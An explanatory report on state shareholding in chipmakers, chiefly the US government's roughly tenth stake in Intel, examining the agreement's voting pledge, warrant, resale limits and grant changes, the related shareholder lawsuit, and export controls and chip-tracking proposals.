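# State shareholding in chipmakers and the control rights it confers

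## How a government can control a chipmaker: as owner, as funder and as regulator

State shareholding in a chipmaker means that a government, or a body it controls, owns shares in a company that designs or manufactures semiconductors. In August 2025 the United States acquired a stake of about a tenth in Intel, and in February 2026 the Japanese government became the largest shareholder of Rapidus, a young company that hopes to make advanced chips in Japan. These holdings matter to AI policy because advanced chips train and run AI systems, and very few factories can produce them. A government with influence over such a factory might use that influence to decide who gets chips, what security functions the chips carry, or how carefully the company obeys export law.

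A shareholding may not give a government a say in how a chipmaker is run. The law review article *The Shareholder President* quotes President Trump's announcement that the country "now fully owns and controls 10% of INTEL". Intel described the same shares as a passive holding, with no board seat and no governance or information rights. How the industry works and what rights a share carries help explain how both descriptions could apply to the same stock.

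### Who makes advanced AI chips

Many companies that sell AI chips do not make them. Nvidia, for example, is "fabless", meaning that it designs processors but does not run a fab, or chip factory. It sends its designs to a foundry, a business that makes chips designed by other companies. The dominant foundry is TSMC of Taiwan, which made over 90 percent of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Intel and Samsung design chips, make them in their own fabs and also manufacture chips for other companies.

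There are few leading-edge fabs because they are so expensive to build. Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, put forward a rule, credited to the Intel board member Arthur Rock, that the cost of building a fab doubles every four years. Conversable Economist's *Semiconductors Moore's Law and Rock's Law* (2025), drawing on work by Brian Albrecht and colleagues, reports that one advanced fab now costs more than $10 billion and that TSMC typically puts 30 to 50 percent of its revenue into capital spending. A company that makes only its own chips struggles to keep such a plant busy. A foundry can pool orders from many designers, whose demand rises and falls at different times, and spread its research costs across all of them. This is largely why chip design and manufacturing split into separate businesses.

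By 2026 Intel, Samsung and TSMC were bringing 2-nanometre manufacturing, the newest generation, to market. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) dates the first such devices from Intel and Samsung to the first quarter of the year, ahead of TSMC's. SemiWiki considers Rapidus still years behind TSMC in both timing and capacity. Lapedus, in *Foundryecosystem Report*, describes a shortage of leading-edge foundry capacity and of some of the advanced packaging that turns bare chips into finished ones.

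The division of labour between chip designers and foundries makes it harder for a government to control chips through ownership. A foundry chooses which designers get factory time, and that choice matters a lot in a shortage. But the designer usually decides what functions go into an AI chip and who buys it, and shares in a foundry give a government no vote at a designer such as Nvidia.

### What a share lets its holder do

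Intel is a Delaware company, and Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* places management of the business under a board of directors, so shareholders do not run the company. Every American state has an equivalent provision, as Open Casebook notes, and many other jurisdictions follow the same principle, though the details vary.

Shareholders elect the directors each year, normally with one vote per share, under the Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders* and the sections that follow it. They also vote on a short list of fundamental matters, such as mergers and changes to the charter, the founding document that fixes the rights of each class of share. The directors appoint the chief executive and the other officers, who with their staff decide which customers to serve, what to make and how to comply with the law.

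A shareholder with 10 percent of a company's votes has limited influence. If the holders of four-fifths of the shares vote, it casts one vote in eight, which can decide a close contest. Removing a director takes a majority of all the shares entitled to vote, so a 10 percent holder cannot do it alone. Delaware law treats a shareholder as controlling if it has a majority of the voting power or the right to choose most of the board. A holder with at least a third of the voting power also qualifies, but only if it has managerial authority over the business and, in practice, as much power as a majority owner.

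Suppose a government owns a tenth of a foundry and wants it to turn away a particular customer. Ordinary company law gives the government no right to order the sales staff to do so. It can vote against the directors at the next annual meeting. If enough other shareholders agree, a new board may appoint a new chief executive, who may then drop the customer. A rule forbidding the sale would stop it on the day the rule took effect, without a shareholder vote.

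Directors owe duties of loyalty and care "to the corporation and its stockholders", in the words of the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*. A director nominated by one large shareholder owes the same duties as the rest and is not that shareholder's delegate. Directors owe these duties to all the shareholders because all of them have put money at risk and handed control of it to the board. A director who took orders from one shareholder would be spending the others' money on that shareholder's purposes, even if the purpose was national security.

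This protection has limits. Under Delaware's "business judgment rule", courts will not second-guess a decision that a board without conflicts of interest made carefully and in good faith, even if it turned out badly. A board may well conclude that pleasing the government is good for the company. The D&O Diary's *Intel Derivative Suit Tests Governance Implications of Government Equity Stakes* (2026) describes a possible dispute in which shareholders accuse directors of protecting a relationship with a regulator at the expense of the share price, and directors reply that cooperation secured funding the company needed. Directors have no discretion, however, to have the company break the law to make a profit, and they must make a good-faith effort to see that it has policies for complying. For a chipmaker's board, that duty includes compliance with export controls, whoever owns the shares.

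### Shares and contracts that change the default

Under Delaware law, the board manages the company unless the charter provides otherwise. The charter can also give one class of shares its own right to elect directors. Lawyers use these options, together with ordinary contracts, to give an investor more or less power than its shares would normally carry.

A *passive stake* gives its owner less control, because the owner has agreed not to seek board seats or direct the company, and usually accepts limits on how it votes. Under the terms of the American holding in Intel, for example, the Commerce Department must vote as Intel's board recommends, with exceptions listed in Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025). Pledging a tenth of the votes to the board still makes it harder for anyone else to defeat the board, and Intel warned its other shareholders of this.

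A *golden share* is a special share, often a single one, that lets its holder veto listed decisions however little of the company it owns. The US government took one when it allowed Nippon Steel to buy U.S. Steel, as Lichtenberg (2025) recounts in *Days after Intel CEO meets with Trump*. Because a veto only blocks decisions, the holder can stop the company from closing a plant, if the list includes closures, but cannot make it build one.

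A *convertible class share* has no vote, but its holder can exchange it for voting shares when stated conditions are met. A government might, for instance, hold shares that carry no vote while a new foundry keeps to its business plan but can be converted if the foundry runs out of money. Such a holding can influence managers long before anyone converts it, because they know which conditions would allow conversion.

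A *warrant* is a right to buy new shares from a company at a fixed price, sometimes only after a stated event. The US government's warrant lets it buy Intel shares at $20 each, but only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business falls below 51 percent. A warrant gives the government no votes until the government exercises it, but the prospect of having to issue cheap new shares may discourage a company from triggering it.

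A *covenant* is a promise in a funding contract to do or not do something, with a remedy such as repayment if the company breaks it. It requires no shareholding. A chipmaker that accepts a grant might promise to finish a fab by a certain date and to return the money if it does not.

### Three sources of power, and a test

A government can stand in three relations to a chipmaker, and public argument about state shareholding tends to run them together.

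As an *owner*, a government has the votes, vetoes and conversion rights that come with its shares. As a *funder*, it has only the rights it negotiated in a contract. One such contract was the Direct Funding Agreement of November 2024, in which the Commerce Department promised Intel grants under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking. Another is the arrangement under Secure Enclave, a programme that pays Intel to make chips for defence and intelligence use. As a *regulator*, the government has powers by law over any company, including those in which it has never owned shares.

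When the Commerce Department bought into Intel, it gained powers as an owner but gave up powers as a funder, because it agreed to treat Intel's obligations under the grant contract as discharged, as far as the law allowed and except for Secure Enclave. A government can also extract a great deal through regulation, without buying shares. *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (Price, Liedtke and Buckley, 2025) reports that in the same month the administration was requiring Nvidia and its rival AMD to hand over 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales in China in exchange for export licences.

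The rest of this account tests whether each shareholding lets the government do something it could not do under existing law or through a contract it could have signed as a funder or customer. A right to forbid sales to China would mostly fail this test, because export law already covers them. A veto over closing a domestic fab is more likely to pass, since export law does not stop a company from shutting a factory, but a covenant in a grant contract might have achieved the same result. Similarly, a repayment clause could have penalised a sale of Intel's foundry business, as the government's warrant does.

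The test allows for shares that make an existing power quicker or easier to use, but it must also allow for shares that weaken one. *The Shareholder President* imagines a chemical company in which the government has become the largest shareholder. Regulators begin to investigate whether the company hid evidence that its main product causes cancer, and the president, who has boasted of the investment and faces an election, orders them to stop. International standards address such conflicts. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2025) warns of friction inside government when regulators bring enforcement actions against companies that the state controls. It also warns that an owner that is too passive leaves insiders free to serve themselves. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How the Return of the Shareholder State Affects Corporate Governance*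 draws the usual conclusion that governments should clearly separate the roles of shareholder and regulator. In the Intel case, the Commerce Department has both roles. It holds the shares, and its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the export rules for chips.

### Compute controls and on-chip security features

Compute controls are rules on who may buy, hold or remotely use advanced AI chips. In the United States they are chiefly export controls, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has expanded intermittently since October 2022. The latest rule, summarised in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires exporters to obtain a licence for advanced chips if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies based in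 China or other arms-embargoed countries. It also adds licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned customers. Foundries also have duties under the controls, regardless of who owns them. When a designer without approved or authorised status orders certain advanced chips, the foundry must presume that they are restricted data-centre chips, and the new rule narrows the ways to rebut that presumption. One reason to involve foundries is that Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS.

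On-chip security features are functions built into a chip that verify its location, restrict its use or report on it. Interest in them comes from smuggling. By one estimate, which Tavenner cites in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, over 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The leading proposal is ping-based location verification, in which a server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay puts an upper limit on how far away the chip can be. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research centre, finds that such a system is affordable and would generate useful leads, but that it has significant shortcomings that have had too little attention. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act, a bill before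 Congress, "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Yet Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says that staff from Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill may not require any change to the chip, because the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), also counts periodic on-site audits as a "chip security mechanism".

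## The Intel agreement, clause by clause

The United States government holds its Intel shares under the Warrant and Common Stock Agreement, which Intel and the Commerce Department made on August 22, 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, signed it, and President Trump added his signature beneath theirs. Intel filed the full text with the securities regulator three days later. Court filings described in TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026) suggest that Intel had little choice about the stake, but the contract sets out what the government can do with it. Nearly half of the contract's 27 pages cover how the government may resell its shares, while the voting clause takes up less than a page.

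### The money and the shares

The government agreed to pay Intel $8.87 billion that it had already awarded under two programmes. In return, Intel agreed to issue 433,323,000 shares at an average of $20.47 each.

Most of the money, $5.695 billion, was the unpaid part of the CHIPS Act grants promised in the Direct Funding Agreement. Commerce paid all of it when the deal closed on August 27, 2025, and received 274,583,000 shares, or $20.74 a share. The other $3.1748 billion is for Secure Enclave, and the government pays it in stages as Intel does the work. Intel put 158,740,000 shares into escrow against that sum, at exactly $20 a share.

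Intel holds the escrowed shares itself, whereas a neutral third party would usually hold them until the conditions for release were met. Each time Intel receives $20 of Secure Enclave money, it transfers one share to Commerce. Until then, Commerce has "no ownership, voting, economic or other rights" in that share. Intel's second-quarter report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), lists 143 million shares still in escrow on June 27, 2026. Intel had therefore released about 16 million shares in ten months, matching roughly a tenth of the promised payments. It released 13 million of them in the first half of 2026, and at that rate the rest would take more than five years.

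If the government has not paid the full amount by the last date for Secure Enclave payments, Commerce receives half of the shares still in escrow without paying for them, and Intel cancels the other half. Intel told investors that this applies whatever the reason for the missing payments, so it would presumably apply even if the government had decided to stop paying.

Under this clause, the government can pay $20 for each escrowed share and get the whole share, or pay nothing and eventually get half of it. The two choices are worth the same when Intel trades at $40. At about $24.80, the share price when the parties signed, the government would have gained $4.80 per share by paying and $12.40 by not paying. At $56.28, the closing price on November 6, 2026, it gains $36.28 by paying and $28.14 by not paying. These sums leave out the defence work that the payments also buy, which is the purpose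 of the programme. Still, the clause weakens Intel's protection if the government wants to withhold money.

The fixed price of $20 has also distorted Intel's accounts. Intel owes the government shares at that price no matter how high the market price goes, so it records a loss when its stock rises. In the second quarter of 2026, Intel made an operating profit of $1.8 billion but recorded a $12.5 billion loss on the escrowed shares and reported a net loss of $11.0 billion.

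### How much of Intel the government owns

Intel and the government announced a 9.9 percent stake. Intel had about 4.377 billion shares outstanding before the deal, and 9.9 percent of that is 433,323,000, exactly the number of shares in the contract. The parties probably chose the percentage first and calculated the number of shares from it. But the government's shares were newly issued, which raised the total to about 4.81 billion and made its stake 9.0 percent.

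The same announcement described the government's warrant as covering "an additional five percent" of Intel. That figure is based on the enlarged total, since the warrant's 240,516,150 shares are 5 percent of 4.81 billion. The two percentages have different denominators, so they should not be added together.

Even 9.0 percent overstates the government's voting power, because it includes the escrowed shares. On the day the deal closed, Commerce owned 274.6 million shares out of about 4.65 billion, or 5.9 percent.

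Intel has since sold a lot of stock to other investors, which dilutes the government's holding because the total number of shares grows while the number the government owns stays the same. Intel sold 87 million shares to the Japanese investment group SoftBank in September 2025 at $23 each (Intel, 2025). In December it sold 215 million to Nvidia at $23.28. The largest cash sale came in August 2026, when Intel offered 210.5 million shares to the public at $95. The banks running the sale had an option to buy 31.6 million more and used it in full, according to Intel's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026).

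Intel's *Prospectus Supplement* (2026) gives a total of 5.285 billion shares after the sale, including shares from that option but not those in escrow. If no more shares had left escrow since June, Commerce then owned about 290 million, or 5.5 percent. If Commerce eventually receives every escrowed share and Intel issues no others, Commerce will own 8.0 percent.

Public estimates of the stake's value tend to include the shares held in escrow. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning for Anyone* (Phillips, 2026) values all 433.3 million shares at about $61 billion at the record closing price of $140.94 in June 2026, and at about $24 billion on November 6. The shares Commerce owned outright were worth roughly $41 billion and $16 billion on those dates.

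### How Commerce must vote

The government's shares are ordinary common stock with one vote each, although Lutnick has described them as non-voting. Commerce has given up most of its freedom to choose how to cast those votes. This is worse for anyone who wants to challenge Intel's board than if the shares were non-voting, because they are counted on the board's side instead of being left out of the count.

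Under the pledge in Section 4.6, Commerce must attend every shareholder meeting, in person or by proxy, so that its shares count towards the quorum. It must vote for every nominee and proposal that the board recommends and against everything else. It may not support other shareholders' attempts to act by written consent, without a meeting, unless the board recommends the action.

Commerce may vote as it likes on three kinds of proposal:

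- those about Intel doing, or declining to do, something that would break the agreement or the warrant;
- those seeking to end Intel's relationship with the federal government, or to harm it in a material way;
- those that would materially damage Intel's ability to meet its obligations under the agreement or the warrant.

The exception for Intel's relationship with the government is by far the widest. It covers relations with "any department or other subdivision" of the federal government, and Intel deals with many of them. For instance, Intel makes chips for the Defense Department and needs export licences from Commerce's own Bureau of Industry and Security. The section does not specify who decides whether a proposal would do enough harm to qualify. Commerce would presumably decide for itself and vote, leaving it to Intel to object.

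The exception applies only to the few matters that come to a shareholder vote, so it gives Commerce no say over Intel's customers or chip functions. It also would not easily cover a routine election of directors, because the board's usual nominees would be hard to describe as an attempt to harm relations with Washington. The government would therefore have to vote for the board even if it had fallen out with the chief executive the board employs.

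A sale of the whole company is a more plausible case. If Intel's board recommended a takeover by a foreign chipmaker, and Commerce believed Intel would lose its defence work as a result, Commerce could vote against the deal. But the US government can already block foreign takeovers on national security grounds through its review of foreign investment, so the vote adds most when the buyer is American and the government has no such power.

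### Two possible ways out of the voting pledge

Two other passages might loosen the pledge. What follows is a reading of their wording, which no court has yet interpreted.

Under the end of section 4.6, Commerce never has to vote in a way "inconsistent with applicable Laws". Section 5.6 defines "Laws" to include statutes and regulations, but also guidelines, "directed duties" and "requests" of any governmental authority, "whether or not having the force of law". The US government is a governmental authority under the agreement. On a literal reading, a letter from the White House asking Commerce to vote against Intel's directors would therefore be a "Law", and Commerce could follow it without breaking its voting commitment.

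The parties seem unlikely to have meant this. The agreement also uses the term in Intel's promises about its own compliance, where such a broad definition makes more sense. A judge would probably be reluctant to let one side cancel its main promise by writing itself a letter. Federal law governs the agreement, with New York law filling the gaps, and New York courts read a duty of good faith into every contract. But the parties agreed not to ask a court to resolve doubts against whoever drafted the text, so Intel could not use that common argument. The literal reading is weak, but Commerce might still rely on it to cast a vote and argue about it afterwards.

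Under Section 5.2, amendments normally need both parties' signatures, but Commerce may alter any provision by itself "to the extent required to comply with" later changes in federal statutes. An executive order is not a statute, so the president could not use the clause without Congress. The new statute would also have to *require* the change. If Congress passed a law allowing agencies to vote their shares freely, Commerce would have no ground for an amendment, because it could comply with that law while still voting with Intel's board. A law ordering agencies to use their own judgment when voting would be enough.

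The clause gives a future Congress a simple way to turn a passive stake into an active one. Congress could probably do so without the clause, but the clause removes an argument that the government had broken its contract. The clause does not obviously extend to the warrant, which can be amended only with both sides' written consent.

The government's holding is passive because Commerce received no board seat and pledged its votes, but the agreement would not stop a later administration from enlarging it. Passive investors often sign a "standstill", agreeing not to buy more shares or seek a place on the board. The Intel agreement contains no such clause. The voting pledge covers the shares issued under the agreement and any that come from the warrant, so it would not cover shares that Commerce bought on the stock market. Intel also agreed that its takeover defences, including any "poison pill"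 designed to dilute a large shareholder, would not apply to the government's shares and warrant.

The pledge could be hard to enforce. Intel would have to sue in the federal district court in Washington or in the Court of Federal Claims, which mostly awards money and rarely orders a party to act. The agreement entitles Commerce to a court order if Intel fails to help it resell shares, but gives Intel no equivalent right if Commerce breaks its voting pledge. Intel warned investors that enforcing a contract against the government is uncertain because of the government's legal defences.

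### What the pledged votes do to a contest

The effect of the pledge depends on turnout. Let *g* be the government's fraction of the shares and *t* the turnout among everyone else. The government casts *g* votes and the others cast *t*(1 − *g*). The government's part of the vote is therefore

*s* = *g* / (*g* + *t*(1 − *g*)).

On a proposal decided by a majority of the votes cast, opponents of the board must win more than half of all votes from shareholders other than the government. If the government casts a fraction *s* of the votes, opponents need more than 1 / (2(1 − *s*)) of the votes cast by the other shareholders.

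If the government holds 9.0 percent of the shares and turnout among the other holders is 76.3 percent, the government casts 0.09 out of 0.784, or about 11.5 percent, of the votes. Its opponents need about 56.5 percent of the other votes. The table applies the same turnout to the government's holding at different times.

| Government's holding | Percentage of shares | Percentage of votes cast | Needed from other voters to defeat the board |
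|---|---|---|---|
| At closing, August 2025 | 5.9 | 7.6 | 54.1 |
| At closing, had all escrowed shares been released | 9.0 | 11.5 | 56.5 |
| After the August 2026 share sale | 5.5 | 7.1 | 53.8 |
| After that sale, with all escrowed shares released | 8.0 | 10.2 | 55.7 |

So the board currently starts with a lead of about four percentage points. This could decide a close contest with an activist shareholder, but it would not save directors whom most investors wanted to remove. Intel held its first annual meeting with the government as a shareholder on May 13, 2026, when Commerce had about 5.6 percent of the votes and was obliged to support all of the board's nominees.

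When one of the exceptions applies, the government can vote with the board or against it. At the government's present holding, the board needs 46.2 percent of the other votes to pass an ordinary proposal that Commerce supports, and 53.8 percent if Commerce opposes it. A sale of the company is harder to approve because Delaware law requires a majority of all outstanding shares, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. At the same turnout, the board would need about 62 percent of the other votes with the government's support and 69 percent without it, so the government could seriously hinder a sale but would be far from having a veto.

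### The warrant

Commerce can exercise its warrant for 240,516,150 Intel shares if Intel's ownership of its foundry business falls below 51 percent within five years of the closing (by August 2030). Otherwise, the warrant expires. The drop can result from a single transaction or a series of them. Intel has said it does not expect the warrant to become exercisable.

When Commerce exercises the warrant, it pays nothing and receives only the profit, which is 240.5 million times the difference between Intel's average share price over the previous 15 trading days and $20. Intel chooses whether to pay in cash or in shares of the same value.

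| Intel's share price | Value of the warrant if exercised | Shares issued if Intel pays in shares |
|---|---|---|
| $24.80 (announcement, August 2025) | $1.2 billion | 47 million |
| $56.28 (November 6, 2026) | $8.7 billion | 155 million |
| $95.00 (share sale, August 2026) | $18.0 billion | 190 million |
| $140.94 (record close, June 2026) | $29.1 billion | 206 million |

These are values on exercise. Since the event that would allow exercise may never occur, the warrant is worth much less than this today.

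The warrant is best understood as a financial penalty for selling the foundry business, with hardly any connection to voting power. It gives the government no votes if Intel pays in cash, and votes in just under 3 percent of the company, at the November price, if Intel pays in shares. The voting pledge would cover those shares too.

The penalty for selling the foundry division has become a stronger deterrent since the deal because Intel's stock has risen while the terms have stayed the same. Intel's board might well want to sell the division, which had an operating loss of $3.2 billion in the second quarter of 2025, shortly before the deal. At the share price of that time, the penalty was $1.2 billion, little more than a third of that quarter's loss, and would not have deterred a determined seller. A year later the quarterly loss had shrunk to $2.1 billion, while the penalty at the November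 price was $8.7 billion, or about a year of losses. If investors welcomed a sale of the foundry, the stock would rise further and so would the penalty.

Under this definition, Intel can sell up to 49 percent of the foundry business without triggering the warrant. It can also move the business into a separate subsidiary, because internal reorganisations do not count. Since the trigger depends only on ownership, Intel could close a fab, cancel its next manufacturing process or stop taking outside customers without making the warrant exercisable, as long as it still owned what was left. A government worried about losing domestic chipmaking would need another way to prevent it.

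The 51 percent might also be hard to measure. The warrant does not define "foundry business" in any detail, and the investment firm Brookfield already has a 49 percent interest in the company that owns two of Intel's new Arizona factories. If Intel sold 49 percent of the whole foundry business, its indirect interest in those two factories would fall to about 26 percent. Lawyers could argue at length over whether that counts as falling below 51 percent.

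Other terms protect the value of the warrant. If Intel issues new shares for less than 95 percent of their recent average price, the number of shares under the warrant rises and the exercise price falls. The August 2026 sale at $95 would have triggered this adjustment if the 15-day average had been above $100, but the sale's size would have kept the change well under one percent. If Intel merges into another company or sells substantially all its assets, the successor must take on both the agreement and the warrant, including the penalty for selling the foundry.

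### Limits on selling the shares

Commerce could not sell its shares or the warrant for a year after the closing, a ban that ended on August 27, 2026. Commerce may now sell them, but only in government-sponsored auctions or "broadly-syndicated offerings", in which a group of banks sells to many investors at once. It still cannot sell escrowed shares until they are released.

The broad-offering requirement stops the government from selling a large block of Intel shares to a buyer of its choice, such as a friendly investor or one of Intel's rivals. Section 4.4 also appears to prevent Commerce from transferring the shares to another federal body, such as a sovereign wealth fund, although one could argue that a move within the government does not count as a transfer. Commerce can use the shares as collateral for a loan, and Intel must help with the paperwork.

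Once Commerce sells a share, the voting pledge no longer applies and the new owner can vote it freely, so a sale would reduce the board's protection along with the government's stake. Commerce might pressure Intel by threatening a large sale, which could push the share price down. The agreement weakens this threat somewhat. Intel does not have to assist with more than two underwritten offerings in any 12 months, and it can postpone one for up to 45 days if its board thinks the timing would do serious harm. It can also decline to help with an offering of less than 15 percent of all the shares and warrant shares together, which is about 101 million shares, or $5.7 billion at the November price.

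The resale terms contain the one notable exception to Intel's statement that the government has no information rights. When Commerce sells registered shares, its representatives may inspect Intel's financial records and relevant corporate documents, and Intel's staff must answer reasonable questions. The right is limited to what sellers customarily check before a public offering, so it would not give Commerce standing access to information such as Intel's customer list.

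### Grant conditions that went and grant conditions that stayed

On the day of the closing, Intel and Commerce also amended the Direct Funding Agreement of 2024. Intel listed the changes in a separate filing. The amendment removed:

- the construction and production milestones that Intel had to reach before Commerce would pay, along with certain other conditions on payment;
- Commerce's right to a percentage of each project's cumulative free cash flow above set thresholds;
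- workforce policy requirements, except where the law imposes them anyway;
- most of the other restrictions.

In place of the milestones, Intel certified that it had already spent at least $7.865 billion on eligible projects, about equal to the $5.7 billion it was receiving plus the $2.2 billion in grants that Commerce had paid earlier. Intel also announced that, to make the capital permanent, the government would give up its rights to claw back that $2.2 billion and to share in the profits from it.

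Losing the milestones was probably the biggest change to the government's control over what Intel builds. Before the amendment, Commerce could withhold money if a planned factory fell behind. Afterwards, it had paid the whole sum and held shares whose votes it had promised to Intel's board. Those shares have made a large profit on paper, but they give Commerce no right to make Intel finish a fab. The government still has some hold over Intel as a funder through Secure Enclave, because about $2.9 billion remained unpaid in June 2026 and the programme's own conditions still apply.

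The restrictions that survived the amendment are fewer, and most of them follow from the CHIPS Act itself. Intel may not:

- use CHIPS Act money for dividends, share buybacks or facilities outside the United States;
- enter a change-of-control transaction with a prohibited person or a "foreign entity of concern", the Act's term for organisations tied to certain rival governments;
- expand chip manufacturing capacity in certain foreign countries beyond what the restrictions allow;
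- carry out restricted joint research or technology licensing with certain foreign entities.

If Intel breaks one of these covenants, Commerce may be able to demand repayment of some or all of the awards. The covenants are the closest thing in the arrangement to an export control. Commerce's power to enforce them comes from the grant contract and the statute, so it would keep that power even if it sold all its shares.

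## How the Intel shares were obtained, and the lawsuit over them

The government got its Intel shares after two weeks of pressure, which began when President Trump demanded that the company's chief executive resign. Much of the public record of those weeks comes from Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder who used a right under Delaware law to obtain board minutes and then sued. Most of what the minutes contained was redacted in the public version of the complaint, filed in March 2026. Noah Shachtman of WIRED first reported the redacted text in November 2026.

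### August 2025

In December 2024 Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, told investors that the company's CHIPS Act grant contract was "ironclad". In March 2025 Trump told Congress that the Act was "a horrible, horrible thing", and the administration put Intel's remaining grants on hold so that it could renegotiate them. By late June Intel had received $2.2 billion and was waiting for another $850 million that it had earned and requested, according to Paisner's *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026).

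On August 5 Senator Tom Cotton wrote to Intel's chairman about the Chinese investments of Lip-Bu Tan, who had become chief executive in March. Cotton also noted that Cadence, which Tan used to run, had recently pleaded guilty to illegal sales to a Chinese military university. Two days later Trump posted that Tan was "highly CONFLICTED and must resign, immediately". Trump offered no evidence or details, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Urges Intel CEO to Step Down, Calling Him ‘Conflicted’* (2025). But Reuters' *Intel CEO sought help from Nadella and Huang before meeting Trump* counted some 600 investments by Tan in China, a few of them in companies linked to the Chinese military.

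Tan had never met Trump. Intel hurried to arrange a meeting, and Tan asked the heads of Microsoft and Nvidia to vouch for him. On August 11 he spent about 40 minutes in the Oval Office with Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Trump proposed that the government give Intel more of its CHIPS Act money in return for shares. Two of Reuters' sources said Lutnick had been discussing the idea with government staff for weeks.

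Accounts differ on how much Tan agreed to that day. Trump later recalled saying that the United States should get 10 percent of Intel, and Tan replying, "I would consider that." On another occasion Trump said that Tan had walked in wanting to keep his job and "ended up giving us $10 billion". Paisner infers that the two men settled the deal at the meeting and that the board's later votes were for show. The board's papers make this less likely, because they show the directors still objecting to the terms nine days later.

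The board met on August 14. About a week after the Oval Office meeting, David Shapiro, a lawyer at Commerce, made Intel a verbal offer. The government would release $8.9 billion in grants that Intel had already won, and Intel would give the government roughly a tenth of its stock. In a follow-up call, Shapiro told Zinsner not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He added that Trump expected to announce a deal on those terms that Friday. This account of the call comes from Intel's internal notes, which WIRED reported and *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) cites.

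According to a summary that Intel's directors received, Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse but said that "rejection will have consequences" that he could not predict. He also told Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers.

The directors discussed the offer on August 20 and found that its economic terms "were not, in their current form, attractive to the company". They approved a deal on August 22, the Friday Shapiro had named. Trump announced the same day that the country had paid nothing for shares worth about $11 billion. Lutnick released a video in which Tan welcomed the government as a shareholder, and some Intel employees reportedly joked that it looked like a hostage video.

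In their motion to dismiss the suit, Intel's lawyers reject Paisner's account of a board that gave in. They argue that the board negotiated and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. The minutes give them some support, since the board's objection to the terms "in their current form" suggests that it hoped to change them. Immediate payment was also worth a lot to Intel, which was short of cash and still had construction milestones to meet. However, the government's main demand barely changed, and Commerce got about a tenth of Intel, as Shapiro had asked.

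The notes and the summary are fairly good evidence of a threat, because Intel's own people wrote them before anyone sued. But they are one side's record of a conversation, and Commerce did not answer WIRED's questions. In Lutnick's friendlier version, Tan had already told him that Intel did not want billions in handouts, and the shares made the exchange "fair". Even if Tan said that, it would not explain why a Commerce lawyer needed to warn Intel about the consequences of refusing.

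### The suit

Paisner sued on March 5, 2026 in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company law. The defendants are Intel's twelve directors, Lutnick and the Commerce Department. The suit is mostly *derivative*, meaning Paisner is suing on Intel's behalf, and any damages from the directors would go mainly to Intel. Paisner's status as a shareholder matters because American courts rarely let someone challenge government spending merely as a taxpayer.

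A shareholder must normally ask the board to sue before bringing a derivative suit. Paisner did not, and argues that asking would have been futile. Most of the directors had approved the deal, and Intel had insisted in December 2025 that it was in the company's best interests. Paisner also contends that the directors could not judge the deal independently because they feared Trump would attack them as he had attacked Tan.

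The threats in the notes matter mainly to whether the directors were independent, and do not by themselves make the contract void. Contract law lets a victim of duress escape a bargain, but the victim here would be Intel, which has taken the money and defends the deal. Delaware judges usually look for financial interests or close personal ties when they decide whether a director is independent. Fear of a president's social media posts would be an unusual reason to find that a director was not, but it is also rare for a president to demand a chief executive's removal two weeks before a board vote.

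Paisner also alleges that the directors had no legal opinion confirming that the deal was lawful, and that they failed to consider refusing it, finding other financing or suing for the grants. Earlier that year, Intel's law firm, Skadden, had promised $100 million of free legal work for causes the administration supported. Paisner says that the promise covered work for the Commerce Department itself, and that the board never discussed this conflict of interest.

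### Whether Commerce could own the shares at all

Paisner's broadest claim is that Commerce had no power to acquire Intel stock. A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. Paisner argues that if no statute allowed the purchase, the contract is void, whether Intel gained or lost from it.

Under the CHIPS Act, Commerce gives financial assistance to companies that build or equip semiconductor facilities in the United States, mainly through grants, loans and loan guarantees. The Act neither authorises Commerce to take shares in them nor forbids it. A broad clause allows the Commerce Secretary to enter into contracts, grants, cooperative agreements and "other transactions" on terms the Secretary considers appropriate. An "other transaction" is an agreement outside the usual federal rules for grants and purchasing, which agencies use when they want flexible terms.

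The Justice Department, which represents Commerce, argues that the Act expressly allows the arrangement, according to a Daily Journal report cited by TechSpot. "Expressly" seems too strong for a statute that does not mention shares. The government's best argument is probably that the power to set appropriate terms includes the power to ask for stock. The Biden administration had already used the Act to obtain rights to part of a factory's cash flow in Intel's 2024 grant contract. If the Act allowed that, it is not obvious why it would not also allow Commerce to take shares.

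One good reply is that Congress knows how to authorise shareholding when it wants to, as it did in the 2008 bank rescue, when it told the Treasury to take warrants from the companies it helped. Another is that the Supreme Court has grown reluctant to find large new powers in general wording, though mostly in cases about regulation, and it may treat a contract that a company signed differently. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, calls the use of the CHIPS Act and similar laws to acquire shares "a potentially illegal shift", because earlier governments used them for subsidies, grants and loans.

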